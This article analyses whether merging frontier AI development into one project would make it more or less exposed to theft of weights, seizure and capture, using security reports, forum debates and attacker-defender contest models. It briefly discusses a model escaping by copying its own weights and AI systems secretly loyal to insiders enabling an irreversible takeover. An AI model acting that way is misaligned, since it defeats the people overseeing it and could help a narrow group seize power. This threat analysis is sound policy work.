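# A single dominant AI project as a target for theft, seizure and capture

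## What a single AI project would be and what it would hold

A single AI project is one organisation, public, private or mixed, that does all the frontier AI development in a country, an alliance or the world. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. No single project exists now, and several companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the strongest models. Since 2024, a number of researchers, officials and commentators have either called for that work to be combined in one project or predicted that governments will combine it. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that.

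Security is one part of the dispute over whether to centralise AI development. A single project would be easier to protect, but it would also be the one project worth stealing from, seizing or capturing for private ends. Which of these matters more depends a good deal on what kind of organisation the project is and what it holds.

### Forms a single project could take

A single AI project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under that model, the government would own the laboratories, employ the researchers and decide what they built. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the original's cost at about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, the equivalent of $100 billion today. Private firms already spend more. *America's Superintelligence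 Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, cites an expected $300 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025 by the largest cloud companies, most of it for AI. That is nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and a state that wanted to own all of this infrastructure would have to buy it or build it again.

Partly for this reason, the more detailed proposals describe a public-private partnership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched one in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government would form a joint venture, the labs would merge under some official pressure, and the Pentagon would deal with the result much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In Harris and Harris's more specific plan, the Department of Energy would supervise the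 project and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. The companies would do the daily research, because most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run something so fast-moving. Investors would earn a return from whichever models the project could safely sell.

A single project could also come about without a plan, if one company outgrew the rest. Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers two ways this might happen. Training runs might become so expensive that only one firm could pay for them, or the leading firm might automate its own AI research, use each model to build the next one faster, and pull too far ahead for anyone to challenge it. Forethought thinks neither outcome is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer firms, but if the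 market's revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second firm can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. Forethought suggests restraining a runaway leader by requiring it to sell rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This rule would only help if a government imposed it before the leader had grown too strong to regulate.

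Governments could also build frontier AI jointly. This would be a bigger step than inspection, the focus of much of the discussion about international institutions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes the interest in an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes but builds no weapons. Aschenbrenner expects a coalition of democracies to form around an American effort, while Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. In most of these proposals, then, a "single" project would be the only one in the West, and Chinese developers would remain outside it and keep competing.

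### Who has proposed it, and why

Aschenbrenner was mainly making a forecast. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site, whether or not people in the industry liked the idea. He also thought it was the least bad choice. He argued that startups could not keep out Chinese intelligence once stealing the weights became its top priority. He also argued that chief executives should not command what would amount to the world's strongest weapon, and that constitutional governments have long practice in restraining armed force. In a crisis, he added, somebody would have to decide quickly and on poor evidence whether to delay a training run for safety while a rival was catching up. He conceded that a government might handle this badly.

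As of December 2026, the leading American labs are still separate private companies, though the period his forecast covers has not ended. The forecast relies heavily on a loose analogy between AI and the atomic bomb. Electricity, steel and computing are all indispensable to modern war, yet governments mostly buy them from private suppliers.

The idea gained official backing on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The plan was less centralised than that phrase suggests. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, published by The Decoder, reports that the Commission wanted long-term contracts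 and funding for leading AI companies, and a government can fund several rivals without merging any of them. The motive was competition with China, and Axios (2025) observed that the proposal reached a Congress and an administration eager to win that contest and not inclined to regulate the industry much. In February 2025, as Gibbons records, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race already under way among private firms "Manhattan Project 2".

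Gladstone AI's report followed in April 2025, after a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They therefore recommended securing the research before speeding it up, since progress in a poorly secured lab helps the thief as much as the owner. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out whole passages, so outsiders cannot check the strongest claims. They also say that the labs need better protection whether or not a national project starts, which makes the report a weaker argument for merging the labs than its title implies.

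By 2026 the call had spread to people with different worries. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (the state taking shares or a cut of the profits). Public ownership and centralisation are separate questions, though, because a government could own three rival labs and a private monopoly could run the only project.

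Several arguments on each side do not concern theft or takeover. A merged Western project would have no Western competitor to outrun, so it could more easily spend part of its lead on safety work, which rival labs can do only if they coordinate. Forethought accepts this but expects the gain to be modest, because regulation could also slow a race and because competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. China might also centralise in response, which would speed up the remaining race. Chessen and Martell doubt that the United States would necessarily win it, given how quickly China builds power stations and other large infrastructure. Pooling chips could speed up innovation, though bureaucracy could slow it down. R Street objects that people find out which ideas are good through competition, and that officials would be choosing among them in advance.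 Chessen and Martell want an open, civilian programme, modelled on the Apollo moon landings, to spend public money on technical approaches that the industry neglects. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, chiefly because it concentrates power, but its researchers hold this view loosely and think that how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are.

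### How concentrated frontier AI already is

Even before a merger, only a few companies lead the American AI industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China's capability is spread across dozens of firms, including a food-delivery company and an offshoot of a hedge fund. Gul considers this a national strength because there is "no single point of failure", so the country can keep competing even if one or two companies stumble. An American merger would leave the United States with even fewer independent developers.

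Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such models trail the frontier by taking each model's score on a common index and looking back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

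Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found an average lag of four months on its index in the first part of 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

These figures compare only public models, and the leaders have better ones in private. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". Raschka also acknowledges that labs may have reached the scores on the index earlier, with models they kept private. The gap between the leaders and the open-weight developers is therefore probably wider than three months. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much, and Chinese firms may be holding models back as well.

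The two groups differ more in hardware than in test scores. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

None of the leading projects seems to be far ahead of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses independently within the same few months, which makes it unlikely that either company is far ahead in that field. Late 2026 thus falls between a concentrated world, in which one project holds frontier capability, and a diffused world, in which several independent projects hold roughly equal capability.

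### What the project would hold

Some of a project's assets are information, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. The clearest example is a finished model's weights, a large file. Anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Aschenbrenner, in the security chapter of Situational Awareness, judged that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have gained China little. He worried about a later model that could do AI research by itself, because a copy would let a country far behind begin automated research at the leader's level.

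He thought the theft of algorithmic insights was more urgent. These are the methods and know-how for training models, and they exist in code, documents and people's heads. He estimated that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so keeping a few years of insights secret could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more hardware. Thousands of people had access to the most important of these secrets in 2024, he wrote, although perhaps only dozens at any lab needed the working details of a given breakthrough. People can also leak an insight in conversation, without transferring a file.

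Unreleased findings, such as the cryptographic weaknesses, are a newer kind of asset. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research. A thief could copy such a finding in minutes. Its value to an attacker shrinks as defenders replace the vulnerable systems, and both companies now aim to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Its value would also shrink if another lab made the same discovery, as happened with these weaknesses.

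An intruder may steal some of a data centre's computing time but cannot copy the data centre itself. Controlling the machines requires occupying the site, commandeering it or gaining authority over the people who run it. Destroying the machines is far cheaper. Harris and Harris estimate, based on interviews with a special forces operator and a data centre's head of security, that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months.

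Researchers can share what they know without leaving their jobs, but they can work for only one employer at a time. A rival can hire them away, and Aschenbrenner imagined offers of $100 million. A government that took over a lab might gain its buildings and chips within a day, but the researchers could then resign.

The last asset is the authority to decide who may run the strongest model, on what tasks, with which safeguards, and when the public gets it. Gibbons compares the heads of today's frontier companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because they too individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. With several companies, a customer refused by one can go to another, and a reckless release by one does not commit the rest. A merger would concentrate this authority in one office. Stealing the weights does not confer that authority,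 because a thief controls only the stolen copy. Anyone who wants to direct the project's own systems on its own chips has to take control of the project or of the people who give its orders.

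## Theft, seizure and capture defined, and the argument from concentration

Someone who wants what a project holds can get it in three ways. Theft is copying the project's weights, insights or access without permission, while the owner keeps the original. Seizure is taking control of the project from its rightful controllers by force or legal compulsion. Capture is making the project serve a narrow interest while its formal ownership and rules stay in place.

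Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, make nearly the same distinctions, writing that control over AI could shift almost instantly if someone hacked the systems, gave them specific loyalties, or took control of them through policy, force or coercion. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, advises a US government project to write one emergency plan for a foreign state stealing the weights and another for an "internal coup", in which people inside the project use its systems to grab power. The second plan might call for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, neither of which would recover stolen weights.

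### Telling the threats apart

| | Theft | Seizure | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner keep the asset? | Yes, but not exclusively | No | In name only |
| Is the loss visible? | Often not | Usually, and at once | Often not |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely | Yes, while courts, legislatures or staff can still resist | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Does the taker need the project's staff and compute? | No, but running a model takes chips | Yes | Yes |
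| Likely agents | Foreign intelligence services, criminals, rival firms, employees | Armed forces, heads of government | Heads of government, the project's own leaders, groups of insiders |

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service that has a copy gains by keeping quiet about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, although intruders had got into leading AI companies in other ways, for example through Microsoft's email systems. *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all the American labs' research and code every night. Andreessen was guessing, but his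 guess is compatible with the lack of confirmed cases.

The victim of a theft cannot recall the stolen copy and can only wait for it to go out of date. A seizure or capture may be reversible, because whoever controls the project usually depends on other people. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company heads have needed boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could take over much of what those people do. If AI also replaced ordinary workers and soldiers, the public would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A takeover that people could have reversed in its first month might then become permanent.

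Automation also matters for the last test. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a firm gets easier to seize as it automates, because a usurper cannot do much with a lab whose indispensable employees refuse to work, and one person is easier to threaten or buy off than a whole team. The usurper still needs the chips, whether or not the firm has automated.

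A government can seize an AI project by law rather than by force. The Defense Production Act lets the US president direct the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might use it to monopolise the computing power for frontier training without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts.

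Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a model that escapes by copying its own weights to outside machines. This counts as theft under the definition above, even though the thief is not human. The owner keeps the original, may not notice the copying, and cannot recall the copy.

### Four invented cases

Suppose an employee sells one of the project's training methods to a rival. This is theft even though the employee was allowed to know the method, because they were not allowed to share it. The project can keep using the method and may never learn of the sale. The buyer still needs researchers and chips to use it. People at quantitative trading firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thinks many AI secrets could be passed on just as easily, though he adds that these firms do manage to keep their secrets.

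Suppose a president orders a lawful government project to serve his re-election campaign, say by writing tailored messages to millions of voters. He has captured the project without taking it from its rightful controllers, since he is one of them. Staff would have to carry out the order, so some of them would know about it and could refuse or tell a journalist. If a statute had put an independent board in charge, and the president sent troops to remove it before giving his order, he would have seized the project first and then turned it to his own purposes.

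A chief executive who keeps the best model for himself is harder to classify, because the company still owns the weights and outsiders do not know how good the model is. He has captured part of the project if he uses the model to enrich himself or outmanoeuvre his board, but he is being careful if he is holding it back because its safeguards are not ready and the board agrees. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish these cases, particularly when leading labs routinely have stronger models than the ones they sell. Someone with authority over him has to know what he does with the model to tell which it is.

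Finally, a foreign partner state might leave a joint project and take a copy of the weights with it. If the treaty forbade this, the partner has committed theft. The theft is unusual because everybody can see it and the partner already has people who know how to run the model, but it still counts as theft, since the four tests only describe what each threat usually looks like. If the treaty allowed each member to keep a copy, the project has split in two without any theft. If the partner also refuses to give back a shared data centre on its territory, it has seized that part of the project.

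### The argument and its reverse

The worry about concentration appeared in print before anyone had worked it out in detail. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compared a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse to take because it can give its owner control of the world. He thought there was something illegitimate about any project that gathered enough power to take over the world, whatever its intentions, because everyone else would then live at its mercy.

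His account of how power corrupts is more useful for judging security. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they do not. Someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards, hears less bad news from subordinates, and may have gained that power by being more willing than others to act badly. An organisation that expects to become very powerful also attracts people who want to control it.

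Cotton-Barratt said that the essay was deliberately one-sided. In the comments under *AI centralization and the One Ring* on LessWrong, he later explained that he wrote it to convey a mood he found missing from the discussion around Situational Awareness, and that he would now mostly link to more substantive research instead. The essay is almost entirely about capture. A version of the argument that also covers theft and seizure goes like this:

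1. A single project holds nearly all of the prize, meaning what an attacker gains by succeeding.
2. Attackers try harder as the prize grows.
3. Defence does not improve enough to offset the extra effort.
4. One loss does more harm when nobody else has comparable AI.
5. So concentration raises the expected harm.

The opposing argument starts from the same merger:

1. A single project has fewer security systems, and perhaps fewer models, to protect than several projects do.
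2. It can spend more on protecting them, and the government's own security services can help.
3. Attackers do not step up their efforts enough to cancel this advantage.
4. Fewer attacks succeed, and this outweighs any extra harm from each success.
5. So concentration lowers the expected harm.

Both sides can accept that a single project would draw harder attacks. Suppose that three labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights to a thief in a given period. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A merged project with a 40 percent chance would be twice as exposed as any one of the labs, but a thief would be less likely to end up with a copy. If one theft is enough to do the damage, the merger raises expected harm only when a theft from the merged project is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a theft from one of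 the three labs. The numbers are invented, but the third premise of the argument from concentration is more demanding than it first seems, because the merged project has to be much easier to rob than a single lab. Otherwise, the argument has to rely on the fourth premise.

### Which premises hold for which threat

The first premise is weaker for theft than for seizure and capture. Three labs of roughly equal ability have similar models, so a spy who copies one gets most of the value of copying all three. Merging the labs makes a copy more valuable only to the extent that pooled chips and ideas produce a better model, or that the thief wants to be its only other holder. For seizure and capture, merging matters more because it combines the labs' chips, staff and authority. Someone who takes over one of three labs controls perhaps a third of the machines and has two competitors, while someone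 who takes over a merged project controls all the machines and has no competitors.

Attackers' effort may not depend much on the number of projects either. Aschenbrenner expects China eventually to put billions of dollars and thousands of people into infiltrating American AI development. His reason is what the technology will be able to do, so three labs would face this effort too. Forethought thinks a merger might still bring more serious attacks, and sooner. Concentration would encourage attempts at capture more directly, since every ambitious person in the government or the company would know which position to seek.

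Theft and capture differ most in how to defend against them. Money, guards and vetting make theft harder, and governments have more of them than companies do. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability down to single digits would require more or less a government project. This is one person's estimate, and it supports government protection more clearly than merging projects. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several projects, but acknowledges that its researchers are not security experts.

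Guards are little use against capture, because they take orders from the person who has captured the project. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. Other people's independence protects against this, and a merger reduces that independence. Cotton-Barratt argues that if there were several projects, the others could punish one that behaved badly. He also argues that their competition to sell services would give the rest of the world enough bargaining power to demand evidence that AI systems are not secretly loyal to their developers. One critic in the LessWrong comments replied that OpenAI already acts against its own charter and that nobody has stopped it. If so, rivals are at best an unreliable check, though they have more reason to resist a takeover than to enforce another company's charter.

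Aschenbrenner is much less afraid of this kind of capture because he trusts constitutional government. In Situational Awareness, he writes that the American armed forces could already seize power, but generals refuse illegal orders, and nobody tries to restrain them by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. Special governance arrangements at AI labs, by contrast, collapsed at their first test. The military precedent is less reassuring for a project whose AI systems could replace the generals, because systems that obey every order would remove the restraint he is counting on. Harris and Harris also support a national project, but they think existing checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, so they want new mechanisms comparable to the nuclear chain of command.

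The fourth premise, that a loss is worse when nobody else has comparable AI, is also stronger for seizure and capture than for theft. After a theft, the original project still has its model and can use it to respond. The theft ends the project's monopoly, which could be disastrous if the thief is reckless, but it does not leave everyone else defenceless. If the project itself is captured, no other organisation is able to respond.

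Some people favour a single project mainly to limit the chances of building a dangerous AI, rather than to guard against spies. A commenter on Forethought's note compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are AI systems that do not share human aims. If one bad draw is enough for a catastrophe, it is safest to have few projects and draw rarely. By the same reasoning, theft is especially dangerous because each stolen copy lets another developer, perhaps a careless one, keep drawing. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that one good project could also rescue the rest, for instance by finding and sharing a way to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend) or by producing convincing evidence of danger. He expected this benefit to outweigh the added risk by a large margin for the next few years, but thought the balance could reverse once AI could design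 weapons that might end the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets.

A person can therefore accept the argument from concentration for one threat and reject it for another. Someone who fears Chinese espionage and trusts American institutions will tend to want one project. Someone who thinks several labs can be made secure, but distrusts whoever would run a merged one, will tend not to. People also disagree about what counts as a threat. Ackerman calls for nationalisation, which is seizure by legal compulsion. He regards it as a rescue because he thinks a narrow interest already controls the companies, while the R Street Institute considers it dangerous.

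Forethought is unsure whether centralising would improve information security, because the weights would be harder to steal but more people would try harder to steal them. It expects any benefit to be mainly against weaker thieves, who would give up or fail, and less against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. It thinks a merger would make the concentration of power worse, by a little or a lot depending on the design. A single project could have an independent board and a duty to sell access widely, but its leaders could drop these policies without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought mentions one exception. If separate American labs would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a merger that slowed them down might leave power more evenly spread between the United States and China.

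Forethought's researchers lean against a merger because it would concentrate power. That concern decides the question for them partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. They say a higher estimate, or evidence that only a single project could be made secure, might change their minds.

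## Whether a larger prize draws stronger attacks

A merged project might well draw harder attacks, but they only make it less safe if they outgrow its extra protection.

### A contest between attacker and defender

Economists model this comparison as a contest in which two sides spend resources on a prize, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. Gordon Tullock introduced the model in 1980 to study lobbying, and *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2007) lists later uses such as patent races and fights over technical standards. If an attacker spends *a* and an AI project spends *d* on defence, the attacker succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*) and gains a prize worth *V*.

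If an attacker spends a to win a prize worth V and the defender spends d to protect it, the attacker's expected profit is V × a/(a + d) − a. Each extra unit the attacker spends raises the chance of success by less than the one before, so profit is highest when one more unit would add exactly one unit of expected gain. That happens at a = √(Vd) − d, where the probability of success is 1 − √(d/V). If V is no larger than d, the attacker does best not to attack.

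The table shows what happens when three labs merge and pool their defences. All the figures are invented.

| | Prize (V) | Defence (d) | Attacker's spending | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three labs | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Merged project, same prize | 100 | 75 | 12 | 13% |
| Merged project, prize tripled | 300 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Merged project, prize nine times as large | 900 | 75 | 185 | 71% |

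The merged project is safer than each lab was only if defence has grown by a larger factor than the prize. For theft, the second row may be roughly right, since the labs' models are much alike. Seizure brings control of everything the three labs had, so the third row is the minimum to expect. The last row applies only if sole control is worth far more than the three labs' separate values added together, as it might be if the project could overpower every rival. The model suits theft better than seizure or capture, though, because a plotter inside the government mostly risks prison rather than money.

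Merging looks better if a thief needs only one copy and can try all three labs. If the first copy is worth 100 and further copies are worth nothing, the thief's best plan is to spend about 10 on each lab, which gives a 29 percent chance at each and 65 percent overall. The merged project would face the same risk only if its prize rose sixfold, to 600. A commenter on Forethought's note got a similar result from guessed numbers: if an attacker has a 50 percent chance against one project, splitting the effort among three might cut this to 33 percent each, or 70 percent overall. Weak points inside a project matter too. In a related model in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a defender who has to hold every point does as badly as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of points.

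So far the defence has been held constant, but defenders also respond to the size of the prize. Fonseca analyses contests in which one side commits its resources first and the other reacts. If both sides value the prize equally and get the same effect from each unit of effort, the first mover should spend a quarter of the prize's value, and the other side should match it. Tripling the prize then triples both sides' spending and leaves each side's chance of winning at 50 percent.

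Those odds can change with skill and with how much the defender stands to lose. If each unit of defence is as effective as one and a half units of attack, the attacker's chance of success falls to 25 percent, and if it is as effective as two, the attacker gives up. If a theft would cost a lab only 50 while the thief gained 100, the lab would spend only about 6 on defence, and the thief would succeed three times out of four. A private company bears only part of the damage that a theft could do to its country, so it has reason to underspend on defence. A government could correct this by taking over the labs' security in a merger, but it could also pay for better security at several labs or require it by law.

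Fonseca also had volunteers play these contests for money. They spent more in total than the theory predicts, and individuals tended to bid either very high or almost nothing. Making one player stronger still changed the players' expected profits in roughly the predicted way. An intelligence service with a national priority and a secret budget might overspend too. Fonseca ran experiments partly because researchers can rarely observe what real contestants spend or how much they value the prize, and both are even harder to observe in espionage.

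The pessimistic conclusion about large prizes in Tullock's model also depends on how quickly defence reduces risk. In *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024), a defender divides a fixed budget between two sites, and the best division makes the expected loss from each site equal. The more valuable site gets more, but the extra amount grows only with the logarithm of its relative value. A site a hundred times as valuable as the other needs only twice the extra defence of one ten times as valuable. In Tullock's model, defence has to grow in proportion to the prize just to keep the odds the same. No published measurements show which model is closer to the truth for AI labs.

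Some defences also protect several targets at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes guarding individual sites from spending on border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which can protect every site. Catching the people who run China's AI espionage would similarly help every American lab, whether or not the labs had merged.

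### What makes a project more tempting

V is best understood as the attacker's gain over the next best option. A thief who could download something nearly as good has little reason to take risks. By Raschka's measure, stealing the best public proprietary model in early December 2026 would have saved a rival only about three months. Stealing one of the labs' unreleased models would have saved more. Even with no improvement in the model, the prize would grow if a merger stretched the lead to a year, or if the merged project stopped selling access because it had no competitors to keep up with.

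In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that holding a model back gives China a motive to steal it. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said that this motive had been limited until recently. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. China could not buy access to test it, so to learn what the model could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it".

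He added that AI developers now hold thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not released its full list because there were too many for it to handle, and patching every affected system can take a long time. A thief with such a list could start breaking into those systems without the model or any chips to run it. A merged project would keep all the labs' lists in one place, though the lists probably overlap.

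Lohn called China's incentives to acquire American models "mixed". He thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, while American companies pursue the highest capability. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and as of late April China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had cleared for export. It also has reason to worry that a foreign model might contain hidden triggers. But Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, the state recruits foreign-based AI researchers, and the three leading American developers say that Chinese firms train on their models' outputs. A government with these priorities might want a stolen model more for study or hacking than as a foundation for its economy.

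*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an earlier opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that some unreleased models are specialised for AI research, so a thief could use them to build the next generation. It also warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about the labs' internal models than American leaders do. This would be less likely under a national project, since the government would be running it.

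People without state backing also targeted Mythos. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The group got in through an outside vendor's environment, and Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, notes that the group belongs to a community that looks for unreleased models. This was theft of access under the definitions used here, and no one has reported that the group copied the weights.

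A software security specialist told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity for Mythos had worked as a challenge, like those in hacking competitions. That is plausible, since nobody needs to break in to use a model that is on sale. But the incident is weak evidence that a larger prize draws more effort. The group's members reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking, so they do not seem to have wanted it for its most dangerous ability. The same source said that they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that they would have looked for unreleased models even if Mythos had been less famous.

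The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December 2026 are a more obvious target for a state. The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they have tightened security around their most capable models. But in their statement they told every intelligence service that the weaknesses exist and who has the details. They could hardly have avoided this, because they want other organisations to replace the vulnerable systems quickly. A thief would also have reason to act quickly, before those systems are replaced. The companies also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign developer that can find the same weaknesses itself has less need to steal them. It is too early to know whether anyone will try to steal the details.

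Better security could also make the prize larger. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that winning a race to AGI is worth less if the loser can copy the winner's weights. Secure weights make the lead last longer, so countries may race harder to get it. The post presents this as a possible side effect and does not claim that it is likely or that labs should leave their weights exposed. Secure weights also make theft more valuable, because a rival who has no other way to catch up gains more from a successful break-in. If V rose as fast as d, the extra defence would not improve the odds at all, but V seems likely to rise more slowly, because the rival's own research limits how long a lead can last, however good the security is.

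### Whether attackers can try harder

Leading intelligence services may already be trying as hard as they can. Harris and Harris believe that China has penetrated all the American frontier labs, and Chinese hackers take on much harder targets than AI companies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says American officials suspect that hackers tied to China got into several government agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Such attackers do not need a merger to notice AI. If the attacker in the earlier example could spend no more than 25, tripling the defence would cut the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 25 percent, however valuable the project became.

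But an agency whose total effort is limited can still concentrate it on one target. A service that had been putting 25 units of effort into each of three labs could put all 75 into the merged project, which would bring its chance of success back to 50 percent. Agencies can also move people from other work. The research organisation RAND, which grades AI security from SL1 (enough against amateurs) to SL5 (enough against the most capable states' top operations), puts those top operations in a separate category. Each can involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these, and there is no public evidence that any of them is yet aimed at stealing a model's weights.

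A competent intelligence service may not need its best people to rob a leading AI lab. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that security assessments placed both companies below RAND's third security level. If defences are that weak, past break-ins are poor evidence of how hard a service could try. In the contest model, too, a weak defence draws a small attack. With a prize of 100 and a defence of 1, the attacker does best by spending 9, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Raising the defence to 25 raises the attacker's spending to 25 but lowers the chance of success to 50 percent. Beyond that point, more defence reduces the attacker's spending. If the labs are as weakly protected as Mehta reports, the first improvements in their security could well draw heavier attacks while still making theft less likely.

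Weaker attackers are easier to deter. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), an attacker makes no effort unless the possible gain is large enough compared with the cost. In the earlier example, a criminal gang that had to spend twice as much as a state for the same effect would have a 29 percent chance against one lab, but it would not attack a merged project with three times the defence and the same prize. A state would keep trying, though its chance would fall from 50 to 13 percent. If the prize tripled as well, neither would be worse off than before. But a gang probably gains less from a merger than a rival state does, because it wants something to use or sell and is not trying to win a race.

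Forethought expects a merger of American AI projects to help mainly against thieves weaker than China. One commenter on its note questioned why China would be an exception, since better security would make theft harder for China too. Forethought agreed that this would discourage China, all else equal, but less than it would discourage others, because China is more competent. It added that a merger might give China new reasons to steal. If pooling American chips left China less likely to reach AGI first by its own efforts, theft would become more attractive. This second argument depends on a merger speeding up American work, which Forethought considers uncertain.

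### Whether attacks would come sooner

Forethought thinks a merger might prompt China to attack sooner, which would give the project less time to build its defences. The same commenter objected that an earlier thief would get a weaker model, and that stealing one does little harm as long as AI progress comes mostly from using more compute and the models are neither dangerous in themselves nor able to automate AI research. Forethought agreed that the stolen model would be weaker, but was not confident that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

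The commenter's point was stronger when Forethought published its note in December 2024. Two years later, unreleased models have helped find flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet, so a thief who moved early would already get something useful. An early operation can also leave behind a recruited employee or hidden access to the project's network, which might still be in place when a much better model arrived. But starting early is risky for the attacker, because a failed attempt can expose the spies and persuade the defenders to spend more.

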